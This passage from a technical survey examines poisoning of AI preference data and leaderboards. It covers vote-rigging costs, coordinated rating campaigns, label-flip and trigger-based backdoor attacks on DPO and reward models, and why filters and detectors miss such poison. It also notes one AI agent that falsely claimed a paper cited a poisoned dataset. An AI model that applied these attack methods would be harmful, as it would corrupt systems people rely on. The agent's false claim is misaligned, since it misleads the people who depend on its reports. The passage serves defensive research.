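The last term is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the models, about $440. With no limits, this is nearly the whole cost. If the site allows 100 prompts per account, moving from second to first takes 450 accounts. Requiring logins raises the price of each account, but honest users may also behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. If the site counted only votes on new prompts, the attacker would need a detector for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, or roughly $99,000 for 45,000 prompts.

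Tests for suspicious voting were less reliable. The researchers flagged any user whose voting record would occur less than 1% of the time among honest users. This caught attackers who voted at random when their target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly false ranking would expose these attackers, but it would also mislead everyone else.

Min and colleagues found similar gaps. A rule against long runs of identical votes removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A test for unusual voting also worked until attackers cast about a fifth of their votes normally. Detection then fell to 20%, while the attackers lost less than 15% of their gain.

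Because attackers can spread votes over many accounts, Min and colleagues also tried filtering the votes themselves. They discarded any vote against a model that was a strong favourite based on past results. The strictest setting applied to favourites with more than a 70% chance of winning. Their attacks still gained six or seven places under it, compared with nine or ten under the loosest. The filter must also distort honest results. If model A normally beats model B 75% of the time, the filter at that setting discards every vote for B, and the new data show A always winning.

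*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem using more than 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, or less than 2% of the dataset, raised many models by two or three places, and up to 10,000 could raise a model by as many as 20. The number needed grew in proportion to the size of the dataset. On a leaderboard with 5 million votes, 2% would be 100,000 votes, which would take 20,000 accounts if each were capped at five votes.

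Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. On a leaderboard the share does matter, probably because all the votes affect the same few dozen scores and each honest vote counteracts the attack. The leaderboard figures may therefore understate the risk to an obscure target, since few of an assistant's honest ratings would affect it.

All of these results come from simulations on past votes. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to rig the real ranking.

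### When every account belongs to a real person

The 2025 study of mitigations acknowledges that a rich attacker could hire many users who vote in ways no test would flag. Fleisig and colleagues showed that the votes don't have to be false. In what they call strategic prompting, people choose questions their favoured model answers well and vote for the better answer. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian, with results copied from genuine votes. As few as 500 prompts could change some models' rankings.

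A site could count each language equally, but language is only one way to pick favourable questions. When the researchers divided prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics, models still rose by up to 14 places. Users of an assistant could do the same by rating it honestly, but only on the kinds of question where they like its answers.

Fleisig and colleagues propose to weaken such clusters by changing the Bradley–Terry formula. Their kernel-smoothed version scores each answer together with its prompt, as an item $x$. It adds up the strengths of all the models that produced similar items:

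$$\tilde s(x)=\sum_z e^{\theta_{m(z)}}K(x,z), \qquad P(x_A \succ x_B)=\frac{\tilde s(x_A)}{\tilde s(x_A)+\tilde s(x_B)}.$$

Here $\theta_{m(z)}$ is the score of the model that wrote item $z$, and $K(x,z)$ measures how similar items $x$ and $z$ are. Repeating a comparison adds weight around both of its answers, so each repetition should change the scores less than the last. At the extreme, if all items in a cluster count as equally similar, both answers get the same score. The formula then gives each answer a 50% chance of winning regardless of the models' strengths, and no number of votes in that cluster can change the ranking.

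This would limit how much anyone could teach an assistant about one narrow subject, regardless of how many accounts they had. It would limit honest users as much as attackers. The measure of similarity would also have to treat a campaign's many ratings as near-copies while treating good and bad answers to the same question as different. Fleisig and colleagues present the formula as a theoretical contribution and have not tested it.

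They did test another change to the formula, which gives more weight to wins by strong models and was meant to counter people who submit extra models to help their favourite. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) simulated an online poll in which voters see a selection of arguments from other participants. With no attack, the selection covered 81% of the reasons in circulation. When a coalition of members who had passed every identity check flooded the poll with arguments that all gave the same reason, coverage fell to 34%. Adjusting for the number of authors raised it only to 44%. The poll selected arguments and did not train a model, but the difficulty is much the same because every member of the coalition is a separate person with a right to take part.

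The Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI systems had 46,000 followers. If 1% of them joined a campaign, a cap of five ratings per account would let through 2,300 ratings, and a cap of one would let through 460. An operator could instead cap the ratings on each subject, for example at 50 for any one obscure product. That would stop a campaign that needed 100 ratings, but it would also stop 100 customers from correcting the assistant if they noticed it giving dangerous advice about the product.

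## Learning rules that resist false or strategic preferences

An operator can change how a model learns from ratings instead of limiting who can rate. Some methods assume that a share of the ratings are wrong and try to correct for them. Others try to ensure that nobody gains by rating dishonestly. Both kinds come with proofs, but most of the proofs cover random mistakes or a single dishonest person rather than a coordinated feedback campaign.

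### Correcting for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance errors reverse each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half. Let $\ell(h)=-\log\sigma(h)$ be the DPO loss on a record when the model gives the preferred answer a lead of $h$. Their noise-corrected loss is

$$\hat\ell(h)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

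The correction subtracts part of the loss that each record would have had with the opposite label. Suppose 100 people all prefer answer A to answer B, but random errors reverse 30 of their labels, leaving 70 for A and 30 for B. With the flip rate $\varepsilon$ set to 0.3, each label counts as 1.75 labels for its own side and −0.75 for the other. A's total is then $70\times1.75-30\times0.75=100$, and B's is zero. This restores the true totals without identifying which labels are false. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the correction works on average for any preferences, as long as the flips are random and the operator knows $\varepsilon$.

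An older method, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide by $1-2\varepsilon$. This moves the model's learned preferences closer to 50%. If 90% of honest people prefer A and errors reverse 30% of labels, 66% of the recorded labels favour A. A model free to fit this pair exactly would learn a 66% preference for A under plain DPO, 56% under conservative DPO and 90% under the noise-corrected loss.

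The correction needs more data. For log-linear policies with $d$ parameters and $n$ labels, the error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

A flip rate of 30% multiplies this by 2.5, so the operator needs about six times as many labels to reach the same accuracy, and a rate of 45% requires 100 times as many. In tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, Chowdhury and colleagues found that their loss held up better under added noise than plain or conservative DPO.

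### When the false labels share a subject

A campaign concentrates its false labels on its target. Suppose 100 of an operator's 10,000 labels are false, and all 100 promote the same blender. Only 20 honest labels concern that blender, and all of them go against it. The overall flip rate is 1%, so the operator sets the correction's assumed rate to $\varepsilon=0.01$. The correction turns the campaign's 100 labels into 100.8 and the honest 20 into 19.2, which slightly increases the campaign's lead. To remove that lead, the operator would have to know that 83% of the labels about the blender were false, and the method doesn't allow a rate above one half.

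The correction can also make false labels more powerful. In plain DPO, a label pushes the model with strength $\sigma(-h)$, which fades as the model comes to agree with it. Differentiating the noise-corrected loss gives a strength of

$$\sigma(-h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the second term stays at 0.75 however confident the model becomes. Honest labels get the same extra strength, so when labels are flipped at random, the extra pushes balance out correctly. On a subject where nearly every label is false, there are too few honest labels to offset the false ones, and training may keep moving the model towards the false answer long after the model already prefers it. In conservative DPO, the strength is $\sigma(-h)-\varepsilon$, which turns negative once the model is more than $1-\varepsilon$ sure. This limits how confident a campaign can make the model,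 but doesn't stop the campaign from changing which answer the model favours.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the chance that a label is flipped depends on the example. This describes a campaign more realistically than a single flip rate for all examples. But if 83% of the labels on the blender favour one answer, they could be false labels from a campaign or the sincere opinion of most buyers. Estimating a flip rate for the blender requires other evidence about which it is.

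### Defending against chosen flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, drop the assumption that labels are flipped at random. Their attacker can flip any $K$ of the $N$ labels, chosen before training starts. The operator knows an upper limit on $K$ but has no clean data and doesn't know which labels are false.

In a log-linear model, flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed vector, and the defence relies on this. The vector's length depends on how much the two answers' features differ and is the same whichever answer the label favours. The operator can therefore calculate how much damage each label could do without knowing whether it is true. The main method, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs that could do the most damage and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs at reduced weight. In the main experiment,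 with $K=48{,}000$, the potentially most damaging pair gets about 9% of its normal weight, and the weights rise to nearly 100% for the last of the $K$ pairs.

Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th largest possible effect and let $\delta=s_{(K+1)}$ be the largest one left after trimming. For any choice of $K$ flips, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient of plain DPO on clean data by at most

$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

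The first term accounts for the honest information that trimming throws away, and the second for false labels that survive it. If the operator removes 100 pairs out of 10,000, each with a possible effect of 1, and the next largest effect is 0.5, the limit is about 0.020, but with no defence, 100 flips could move the average gradient by at most 0.010. The formula's limit is never lower than plain DPO's, because it includes the same sum of the $K$ largest effects. A sharper version replaces the first term with the actual bias from trimming, which may be much smaller. Yang and colleagues state that their bounds don't rank the methods.

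Unlike the proof for the noise-corrected loss, this guarantee still holds when every flip concerns one subject. It just doesn't promise much in that case. To limit how far the parameters move, the theorem divides the gradient limit by the curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data hold the model in place. Suppose $m$ of the $N$ records concern the blender and no other record shares its features. The curvature in that direction is at most of order $m/N$, while $K$ flips can shift the gradient by about $K/N$. The limit on the model's movement is therefore no better than about

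$$\frac{K/N}{m/N}=\frac{K}{m}.$$

The size of the whole dataset does not affect the guarantee. If 100 of the 120 labels on the blender are false, the guarantee is equally weak whether the operator has ten thousand labels in total or ten billion.

The theorem also compares the trained model with one trained on honest labels for the same pairs of answers. It therefore offers no protection against strategic prompting, which needs no false labels.

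### What the experiments showed

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers, described by 384 features from a small frozen language model. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in one of three ways: at random, on the pairs with the largest possible effects, or in a targeted attack meant to push the model in the opposite direction from clean training. They then measured how much each trained policy's probabilities over 100 candidate answers differed from those of a policy trained with plain DPO on clean data.

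| Method | No attack | Random flips | Largest effects | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a pull towards its starting point | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the same pull | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
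| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Noise-corrected DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against the targeted attack, even with the correct flip rate. DR-DPO gives less weight to labels that are hard to fit. This helps only if the false labels are the hard ones, and after a coordinated attack the honest labels may be harder to fit. Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it deletes. In the targeted attack, it deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many honest ones, and did slightly worse than no defence.

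WDPO, a method designed for cases where future preferences differ from those in the training data, had the lowest score against the targeted attack. But it scored almost the same with no attack, so it seems to resist false labels largely by learning less from all labels. The pull towards the starting point probably works similarly. Clean training moved the parameters about 20.2 from their starting point. Under the targeted attack, Trim-K with the pull finished 21.2 from the clean result, so by that measure the operator would have done slightly better by not training on the labels at all.

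Yang and colleagues call the 30% attack a severe stress test. They also tested smaller attacks on three datasets, with 6,000 training pairs each. When the attacker flipped 5% of labels, adding the pull gave worse results than plain DPO on all three datasets, roughly doubling the difference from the clean policy. A campaign against a large assistant would control far less than 5% of its labels, so the operator would accept the defence's drawbacks for little benefit on this measure.

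The measure covers all kinds of prompts, and none of the attacks focused on one subject, so the scores are weak evidence about targeted changes. The guarantees also apply only to log-linear models. In a neural network, the effect of flipping a label changes during training, so a ranking made at the start can become wrong. The experiments beyond the log-linear case used only a small network on top of frozen features.

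Work on corruption-robust reward learning usually sets a similar limit on the attacker. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Mandal and colleagues that assumes an attacker can alter a fixed fraction of the records, both answers and labels. Bukharin and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, assume the attacker can only flip preferences. Limiting the attacker to a fraction of the whole dataset is natural for a proof, but it poorly describes a campaign concentrated on one subject.

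### Why pooled labels reward misreporting

People may also misreport their preferences to get more of what they want, and ordinary preference tuning gives them a reason to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a proof by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to people with different hidden aims ranks answers by Borda count, which scores each answer by the number of other answers it beats, averaged over all voters.

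Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer answer A to B and B to C. The other 40 prefer B to C and C to A. If the operator compares each pair equally often, the scores are as follows.

| | Everyone is honest | 25 of A's supporters falsely prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| B | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.65 |

When everyone is honest, B wins, although 60% of users like A best. A's supporters can change the result if more than 20 of them claim that C, the answer they like least, is better than B.

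The winner also depends on which answers are compared. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. Someone who wanted B to win could therefore prompt the assistant to produce poor answers like C and truthfully mark them as worse than B, which no method that looks for false labels would catch.

An and Du discuss losses that approximate other voting rules. One is Copeland's rule, which scores each answer by how many others it beats by a majority, regardless of the margin. A wins under this rule when everyone is honest, so A's supporters have no reason to lie. But a campaign could still reverse a close majority. No such change is a complete fix, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves that any voting rule with three or more possible winners and no randomness either always follows one voter or sometimes lets a voter gain by lying.

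### One dishonest labeller among many

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this theory to preference tuning. Each of $k$ labellers has a private reward, a weighted sum of known features of an answer. The operator wants the policy with the highest average reward. A learning method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

They proved that two existing methods fail this test. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each person's reward and maximises the average, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. Suppose the first of two labellers cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, and answer B has three-quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both report honestly, A wins with a total reward of 1 against B's 0.75, and the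 first labeller gets 0.5. If the first labeller falsely reports a weight of −1 on feature 2, A's total falls to 0.5, so B wins and the first labeller gets 0.75. MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller, has the same weakness.

One person can do much more damage by lying about something nobody cares about. In a simplified version of the paper's example, ten people each value accuracy with a weight of 1, and answer A is accurate. An eleventh person very slightly prefers answer B, which is inaccurate and uses bullet points. If that person claims to value bullet points with a weight of 11, B beats A by 11 to 10, although its true total is close to zero. The theory limits the damage by capping how strong a reported preference can be, but the lie can still destroy nearly all of the attainable benefit.

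The more consistent a person's labels are, the stronger the preference they indicate. When two answers are otherwise equal, a person with a weight of 1 would sometimes reject the bulleted one, while a person with a weight of 11 almost never would. The attack works because the method estimates this strength for each person and adds the estimates together. If the operator instead pooled everyone's labels to fit one reward model, the eleventh person would contribute only an eleventh of the labels, though the Borda count's incentives to misreport preferences would remain.

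Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method that learns from $k$ people achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Choosing the shared second choice gives an average of 0.99, while always following one person gives about 0.1. Randomness doesn't avoid the problem, because a randomised strategyproof method can only pick at random among rules that each follow one person or choose between two fixed options.

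### A median of rewards

The researchers avoid this result by assuming that the operator can adjust each feature of the answers independently of the others. Their method estimates each labeller's weights from that person's own labels, with a margin of error, and then takes the median weight for each feature across labellers. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error. In the bullet-point example, ten of the eleven weights on bullet points are zero, so the median is zero and the exaggeration has no effect.

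This is the coordinate-wise median from federated learning, applied to people's estimated rewards instead of clients' gradients. It has similar requirements. The operator must know which labels came from the same person, and must be confident that each person has only one account. It also needs many labels from each of them. With $n$ labels per person and $d$ features, a person can gain at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, and the loss in average reward is at most of order

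$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for how well the labelled examples cover the possible policies. With ten features and 1,000 people, the first term is 0.1. Reducing the second term to 0.1 would take a billion labels from each person. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but someone who has left five ratings is well outside the range where it means anything. The theory also has the operator choose which answers each person compares, whereas users of an assistant choose their own prompts.

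The first term depends on the median weight approaching the average as more people take part. This seems to need an assumption that the paper doesn't state, because the two can stay far apart when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 10% of users rely on screen readers and give compatible formatting a weight of 10, while everyone else slightly dislikes it and gives it a weight of −0.1. The average weight is 0.91, so the formatting is worth having, but the median is −0.1, so the method would remove it however many people took part.

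### From one liar to a coalition

The guarantee covers only a labeller who lies alone. A rule is group strategyproof if no group can coordinate false reports so that at least one member gains and no member loses. The median has this stronger property when results lie on a single scale and people prefer results closer to their own ideal.

Suppose seven users want answers of length 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The median is 5. It stays at 5 if the user who wants 8 reports 10, and even if the users who want 6, 7 and 8 all report 10, because they were already above the median. They could raise it by persuading the user who wants 5 to report 10 as well, but that user would then get longer answers than they want. If all seven report truthfully but the group adds four new accounts that report 10, the median rises to 7. The definition takes the set of participants as fixed, so it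 offers no protection against Sybil accounts or recruits who have no stake in the result.

With several features, even two people can manipulate the median. Suppose three users are deciding whether an assistant should use jokes, tables and footnotes. Each wants a different one with a weight of 3 and dislikes the other two with a weight of −1.

| | Jokes | Tables | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 3 | −1 | −1 |
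| Second user | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Third user | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Every median is −1, so the assistant adopts none of the features and everyone gets zero. No single user can gain by lying. But if the first user pretends to like tables and the second pretends to like jokes, the assistant adopts both. The first two users each get $3-1=2$, and the third gets −2. The protection against one strategic person therefore doesn't extend to a pair, even when the assumption of independent features holds, as it does here.

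An and Du list resistance to coalitions as an open problem. They suggest training voting rules against realistic opponents, with coalitions limited in size and in what their members know. They also mention Li, Shah and Giusti, who trained a neural network to combine votes while a simulated attacker altered some of them. A rule trained this way may resist the simulated attacker but fail against a different one.

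When a campaign targets an obscure subject, the median depends on how the operator treats people who have never rated that subject. If 100 accounts promote the blender and the operator counts a million other users as indifferent, the median weight is zero, and neither the campaign nor 100 honest customers can change it. If the operator counts only people who have rated the blender, the 100 accounts outvote the 20 honest raters and set the median.

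## Filtering feedback by content, source and effect

Semantic filtering means accepting or rejecting training examples based on their content or what a model would learn from them. An assistant's operator has the text of every rated conversation, so it can reject a false claim about a blender no matter how many accounts approved it. The operator can also check how each rating came about, or train a trial model on the ratings and see what changes. Published detectors have mostly done badly on poisoned preference data, although most of the tests gave the attacker more freedom than an assistant's users have.

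### Reading ratings before training

An operator can have another language model judge each rated conversation, using written instructions about what to reject. Assuming 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per conversation and a price of one dollar per million tokens, judging 100,000 conversations would cost $100. The judge should not have been trained on the same ratings, because the checking models in the SafetyMix study probably learned from the trolls.

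The operator can use clustering to look for many ratings that would train the assistant to do the same thing. This involves converting each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and grouping conversations whose embeddings are close. There are about five billion pairs among 100,000 conversations, so large systems use approximate searches instead of comparing every pair. A cluster, like a burst of ratings, may be caused by a news event, so someone should read it before the operator deletes it.

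The operator can check factual claims in an approved answer against sources that users can't edit. This would work well for the invented 9% fall in the S&P 500, since official closing prices exist, but badly for claims about an obscure product that nobody else has written about. The operator could refuse to learn any unsupported facts from ratings, but it would then also ignore customers who had correctly noticed a fault.

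The operator can also look for prompts that supply the answer. In the experiments by Hilel and colleagues, the model could hardly have made a particular claim about an invented animal unless the prompt contained it. The operator could remove the claim from the prompt and run it again. If the model then stops making the claim, the user has approved something they supplied themselves. But users also supply the content in many honest requests for translations, summaries and fiction. The operator could spare most of these by excluding only prompts that state a checkable claim and ask the model to repeat it, though a campaign could evade that filter by disguising its claim as a text to summarise.

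### How much a judge finds

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a judge under conditions that strongly favoured the defender. They told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary prompts concisely. They then removed every answer that referred to the target. One remaining answer defined an API as "A software intermediary." Other models trained on the rest still often named the target as their favourite.

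The researchers compared a judge with a filter that looks for unusual word frequencies. In the "informed" tests, the judge received a description of the attack, including its target, and the filter compared the data with a clean version.

| Poisoned data | Found by word frequency | Found by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack with a marker word | 100% | 100% |
| Older attack that teaches a Hitler persona, informed | 100% | 100% |
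| Older attack using Israeli dishes, informed | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets, informed | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

The uninformed judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a larger share than it flagged of Phantom Transfer's poison. After the informed judge filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named the target in 22% to 66% of its answers. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced this to between 8% and 60%.

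This attack would be hard to copy through a feedback campaign. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned data, which it did not in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker also wrote all the answers. A user could ask an assistant to adopt a persona and then approve its answers, but the stored prompt would reveal the persona. The older attacks, which used visible markers and themes, are probably closer to what users could do, and the judge caught all of them.

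Judges can also fail on more ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes contributors who poison a shared training set to extract private data from the finished model. It tested three text anomaly detectors and a judge that assessed each example for relevance, safety and privacy. Most configurations found no poisoned examples.

### Attacks on preference datasets

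In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added poisoned pairs to two public preference datasets to make a model praise or criticise targets such as Coca Cola and Pfizer. Another model wrote the planted answers, which closely resembled good answers already in the data. In some pairs, they labelled a planted answer as better than one that people had rejected. Other pairs trained the reward model to give lower scores to answers that expressed the opposite opinion of the target.

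The poison amounted to 1% of the pairs in the larger dataset and about 5% in the smaller one. The researchers also planted answers in the data for an earlier stage of fine-tuning. The model then went through three rounds in which it wrote 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the one that the reward model scored highest. By the end, 18 of 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning that the share of the model's answers giving the wanted opinion had risen to at least 10%.

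On the smaller dataset, reward models trained on clean and poisoned data both predicted ordinary preferences with 71.8% accuracy, so the usual quality check would not have detected the attack. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider detection ineffective because the planted answers are so similar to the originals.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) needed even fewer changes in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. They chose an answer to promote or demote and flipped the labels on the pairs that most resembled it. Flipping about 90 labels (0.3%) in a dataset of 30,000 safety comparisons gave the attack a 100% success rate against the reward model. The dataset repeats many prompts and answers, so a few flips can cover nearly everything similar to the target.

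The researchers tried three defences on this language-model task. One removed outliers among the text embeddings. Another trained a model, removed the pairs with the highest loss and trained again. The third, ALIBI, added random noise to the labels and then corrected for it statistically. None significantly weakened the attack, though the researchers ran this experiment only once because of its cost. ALIBI worked better on Amazon product ratings, where it reduced the success rate of a promotion attack from 100% to about 60% when 10% of labels were flipped.

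Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, attacked direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a model on preferences without a reward model. They poisoned some of the pairs in a set of 42,537 comparisons by adding a trigger to the prompt and reversing the label. To select these pairs, they trained a model on the clean data and picked those on which it most strongly favoured the preferred answer. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, raised GPT-4's harmfulness rating of Llama 2's answers to prompts with the trigger to 3.4 out of 5. Poisoning the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to only 2.3.

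Without a trigger, the attack needed about 25% of the data, which the researchers call impractical. This is mildly reassuring about campaigns to make an assistant behave badly on every subject. It is less reassuring about a campaign on one narrow subject, such as a product, whose name could work as a trigger.

They tested four ways to find the poison. Looking for outliers in the model's last layer did not reveal it, and neither did grouping examples with similar gradients. The few groups that were mostly poison contained one to five examples each. Removing the tenth of the data with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing low-loss examples caught 60% of the poison chosen with the clean model, but did little against randomly chosen poison. If this filter also removed a tenth of the data, with 5% poison it would have discarded more than two honest pairs for each poisoned one.

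### When the poison looks normal

High-loss filters, like DR-DPO, assume that false labels are hard to fit, which fails when a campaign supplies most of the labels on a subject. With the 100 false labels in favour of the blender and the 20 honest ones against it, a reward model free to fit this pair exactly would give the false preference a probability of $5/6$. The loss is then

$$-\log(5/6)\approx 0.18 \ \text{ on each false label}, \qquad -\log(1/6)\approx 1.79 \ \text{ on each honest one}.$$

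A filter that deletes the labels with the highest loss would delete the honest customers first.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows an extreme form of this reversal. It measures detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. After the model had trained on the poison, a detector that flags high-loss examples scored between 0 and 0.029 on three datasets, because nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than the clean ones. With a false-positive rate of at most 5%, a filter for improbable text found only 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none of the examples with a trigger based on meaning.

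Reversing a detector that scores zero would give it a perfect score, but the operator would have to know beforehand that the poison would look unusually normal. Removing data at both extremes doesn't always work either. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested poisoned preferences for image generators and found that few poisoned pairs fell at the opposite extreme, so checking both ends did not help. Its reward-based detectors found at most 8.6% of the poison at a false-positive rate of 5%.

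Detectors that compare texts with one another also need some honest texts to compare. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) studied poisoned passages that a model retrieves while answering a question. Two such detectors had an AUROC of 0.999 when the attacker planted one passage, but 0.46 when the attacker planted five, which made up everything the model retrieved. The experiment involved no training, but a campaign that supplies nearly all the ratings on an obscure product would create the same problem.

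### How many honest ratings a filter discards

Even with a much better filter, most of the flagged ratings would be honest, which is the same problem the test for campaign accounts has. If 0.5% of 100,000 ratings are poisoned, a filter that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ratings would flag 450 poisoned ratings and 1,990 honest ones.

| | Poisoned | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 500 | 99,500 |
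| Discarded | 450 | 1,990 |
| Kept | 50 | 97,510 |

The filter discards 4.4 honest ratings for each poisoned one. Losing 2% of honest ratings at random would barely affect training, but the errors are more serious if they are concentrated in one group. If a community supplies 5% of the honest ratings and the filter wrongly flags 21% of its ratings but only 1% of everyone else's, the overall false-positive rate is still 2%. People could review the flagged ratings before the operator deletes them, but reviewing all 2,440 at two minutes each would take about 81 hours.

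*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) contains a small real example of the same problem. When 12.5% of the training data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest concern rating were poisoned. The figure was three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%. The counts are tiny, but the proportion falls as the arithmetic predicts.

A filter can work without finding every false label. If the blender has 100 false labels and 20 honest ones, the filter has to remove more than 80 of the false labels before the honest ones outnumber them. A filter that finds 90% of the false labels would leave only 10, whereas one that finds 9% would leave 91 and change very little.

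Partial filtering may help more against a triggered attack. *PoisonBench* fitted an equation in which the logarithm of the attack's effect rises in a straight line with the poisoned share. For Llama 3 8B and the word "Tesla", it is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $r$ is the poisoned share and $f$ is how often the model mentions Tesla after the trigger. Halving the share from 3% to 1.5% would reduce the frequency from about 4.5% to 0.5%. The exact figures deserve caution, because the corresponding equation for Qwen 1.5 14B predicts about 6% at a 3% share, and the main experiment measured about 65%.

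### Where a rating came from

An operator can learn more from a rating by recording how it arose, which takes little storage. Useful details include the time, the age of the account, the model version, and whether the user regenerated the answer many times before approving one. Someone who regenerates an answer forty times and approves only the one that praises a blender is behaving unusually, even if the text looks harmless.

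Preference data often comes from fewer people than its size suggests. Wu and colleagues note that 70 people labelled the roughly 330,000 pairs in the full version of their safety dataset, so four malicious labellers could have poisoned nearly 6% of it. They recommend spreading the work over many people and taking a majority vote on each question. If 10% of labellers belong to a campaign and the operator assigns five labellers at random to each question, campaigners will form a majority on about 0.9% of questions. Voting this way takes five times as many labels, and the operator has to choose who rates what.

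Although ordinary users choose their own conversations, the operator can decide which of their ratings to train on. It could invite ratings on a random 1% of conversations and train only on those. A campaign would then need about 10,000 conversations to get 100 ratings counted. The operator would lose most volunteered feedback as training data, but it could still send complaints to its staff as fault reports.

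Keeping feedback sources separate also helps. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among answers from a poisoned language model. The reward model rarely chose answers that mentioned the target until most of the available answers did. An operator could similarly use a reward model trained only on hired raters' labels to check a model trained on user feedback. This would work for Coca-Cola but not for an obscure product that the reward model has no information about.

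Language models should not decide by themselves whether a source is trustworthy. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents chose datasets for research, and some of the datasets were poisoned. No combination of agent and instructions detected the poisoning more than 14% of the time. One agent claimed that a peer-reviewed paper cited the poisoned dataset, but the paper cited an older one. The operator's logs are better evidence, since the people running a campaign can't easily edit them.

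### Estimating what each rating does

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training record counted slightly more. For record $i$, the estimated effect on a set of trusted examples is

$$\mathcal I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i,$$

where $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the record's loss, $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the trusted examples, and $H$ measures the curvature of the training loss. A positive number means that the record makes the model worse on the trusted examples. With a single parameter, a record with gradient −1 and a curvature of 2 would push the parameter up by 0.5 per unit of extra weight. If the trusted loss rises by 4 for each unit of the parameter, the record's influence is 2.

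In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores could detect biased labels in human preference data. They flipped 6.6% of 15,000 labels to favour longer answers, or 4.2% to favour flattering ones, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. The influence scores detected the flipped labels with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, against about 0.6 for the other scoring methods. The influence scores also found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did at the same false-positive rate.

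Computing a gradient for every record takes the most time. Min, Lee and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which reduces the storage for 100,000 records from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes. The compression took 11.1 hours, and computing the scores took another 92 seconds. An operator could therefore store the compressed gradients once and check many subjects against them.

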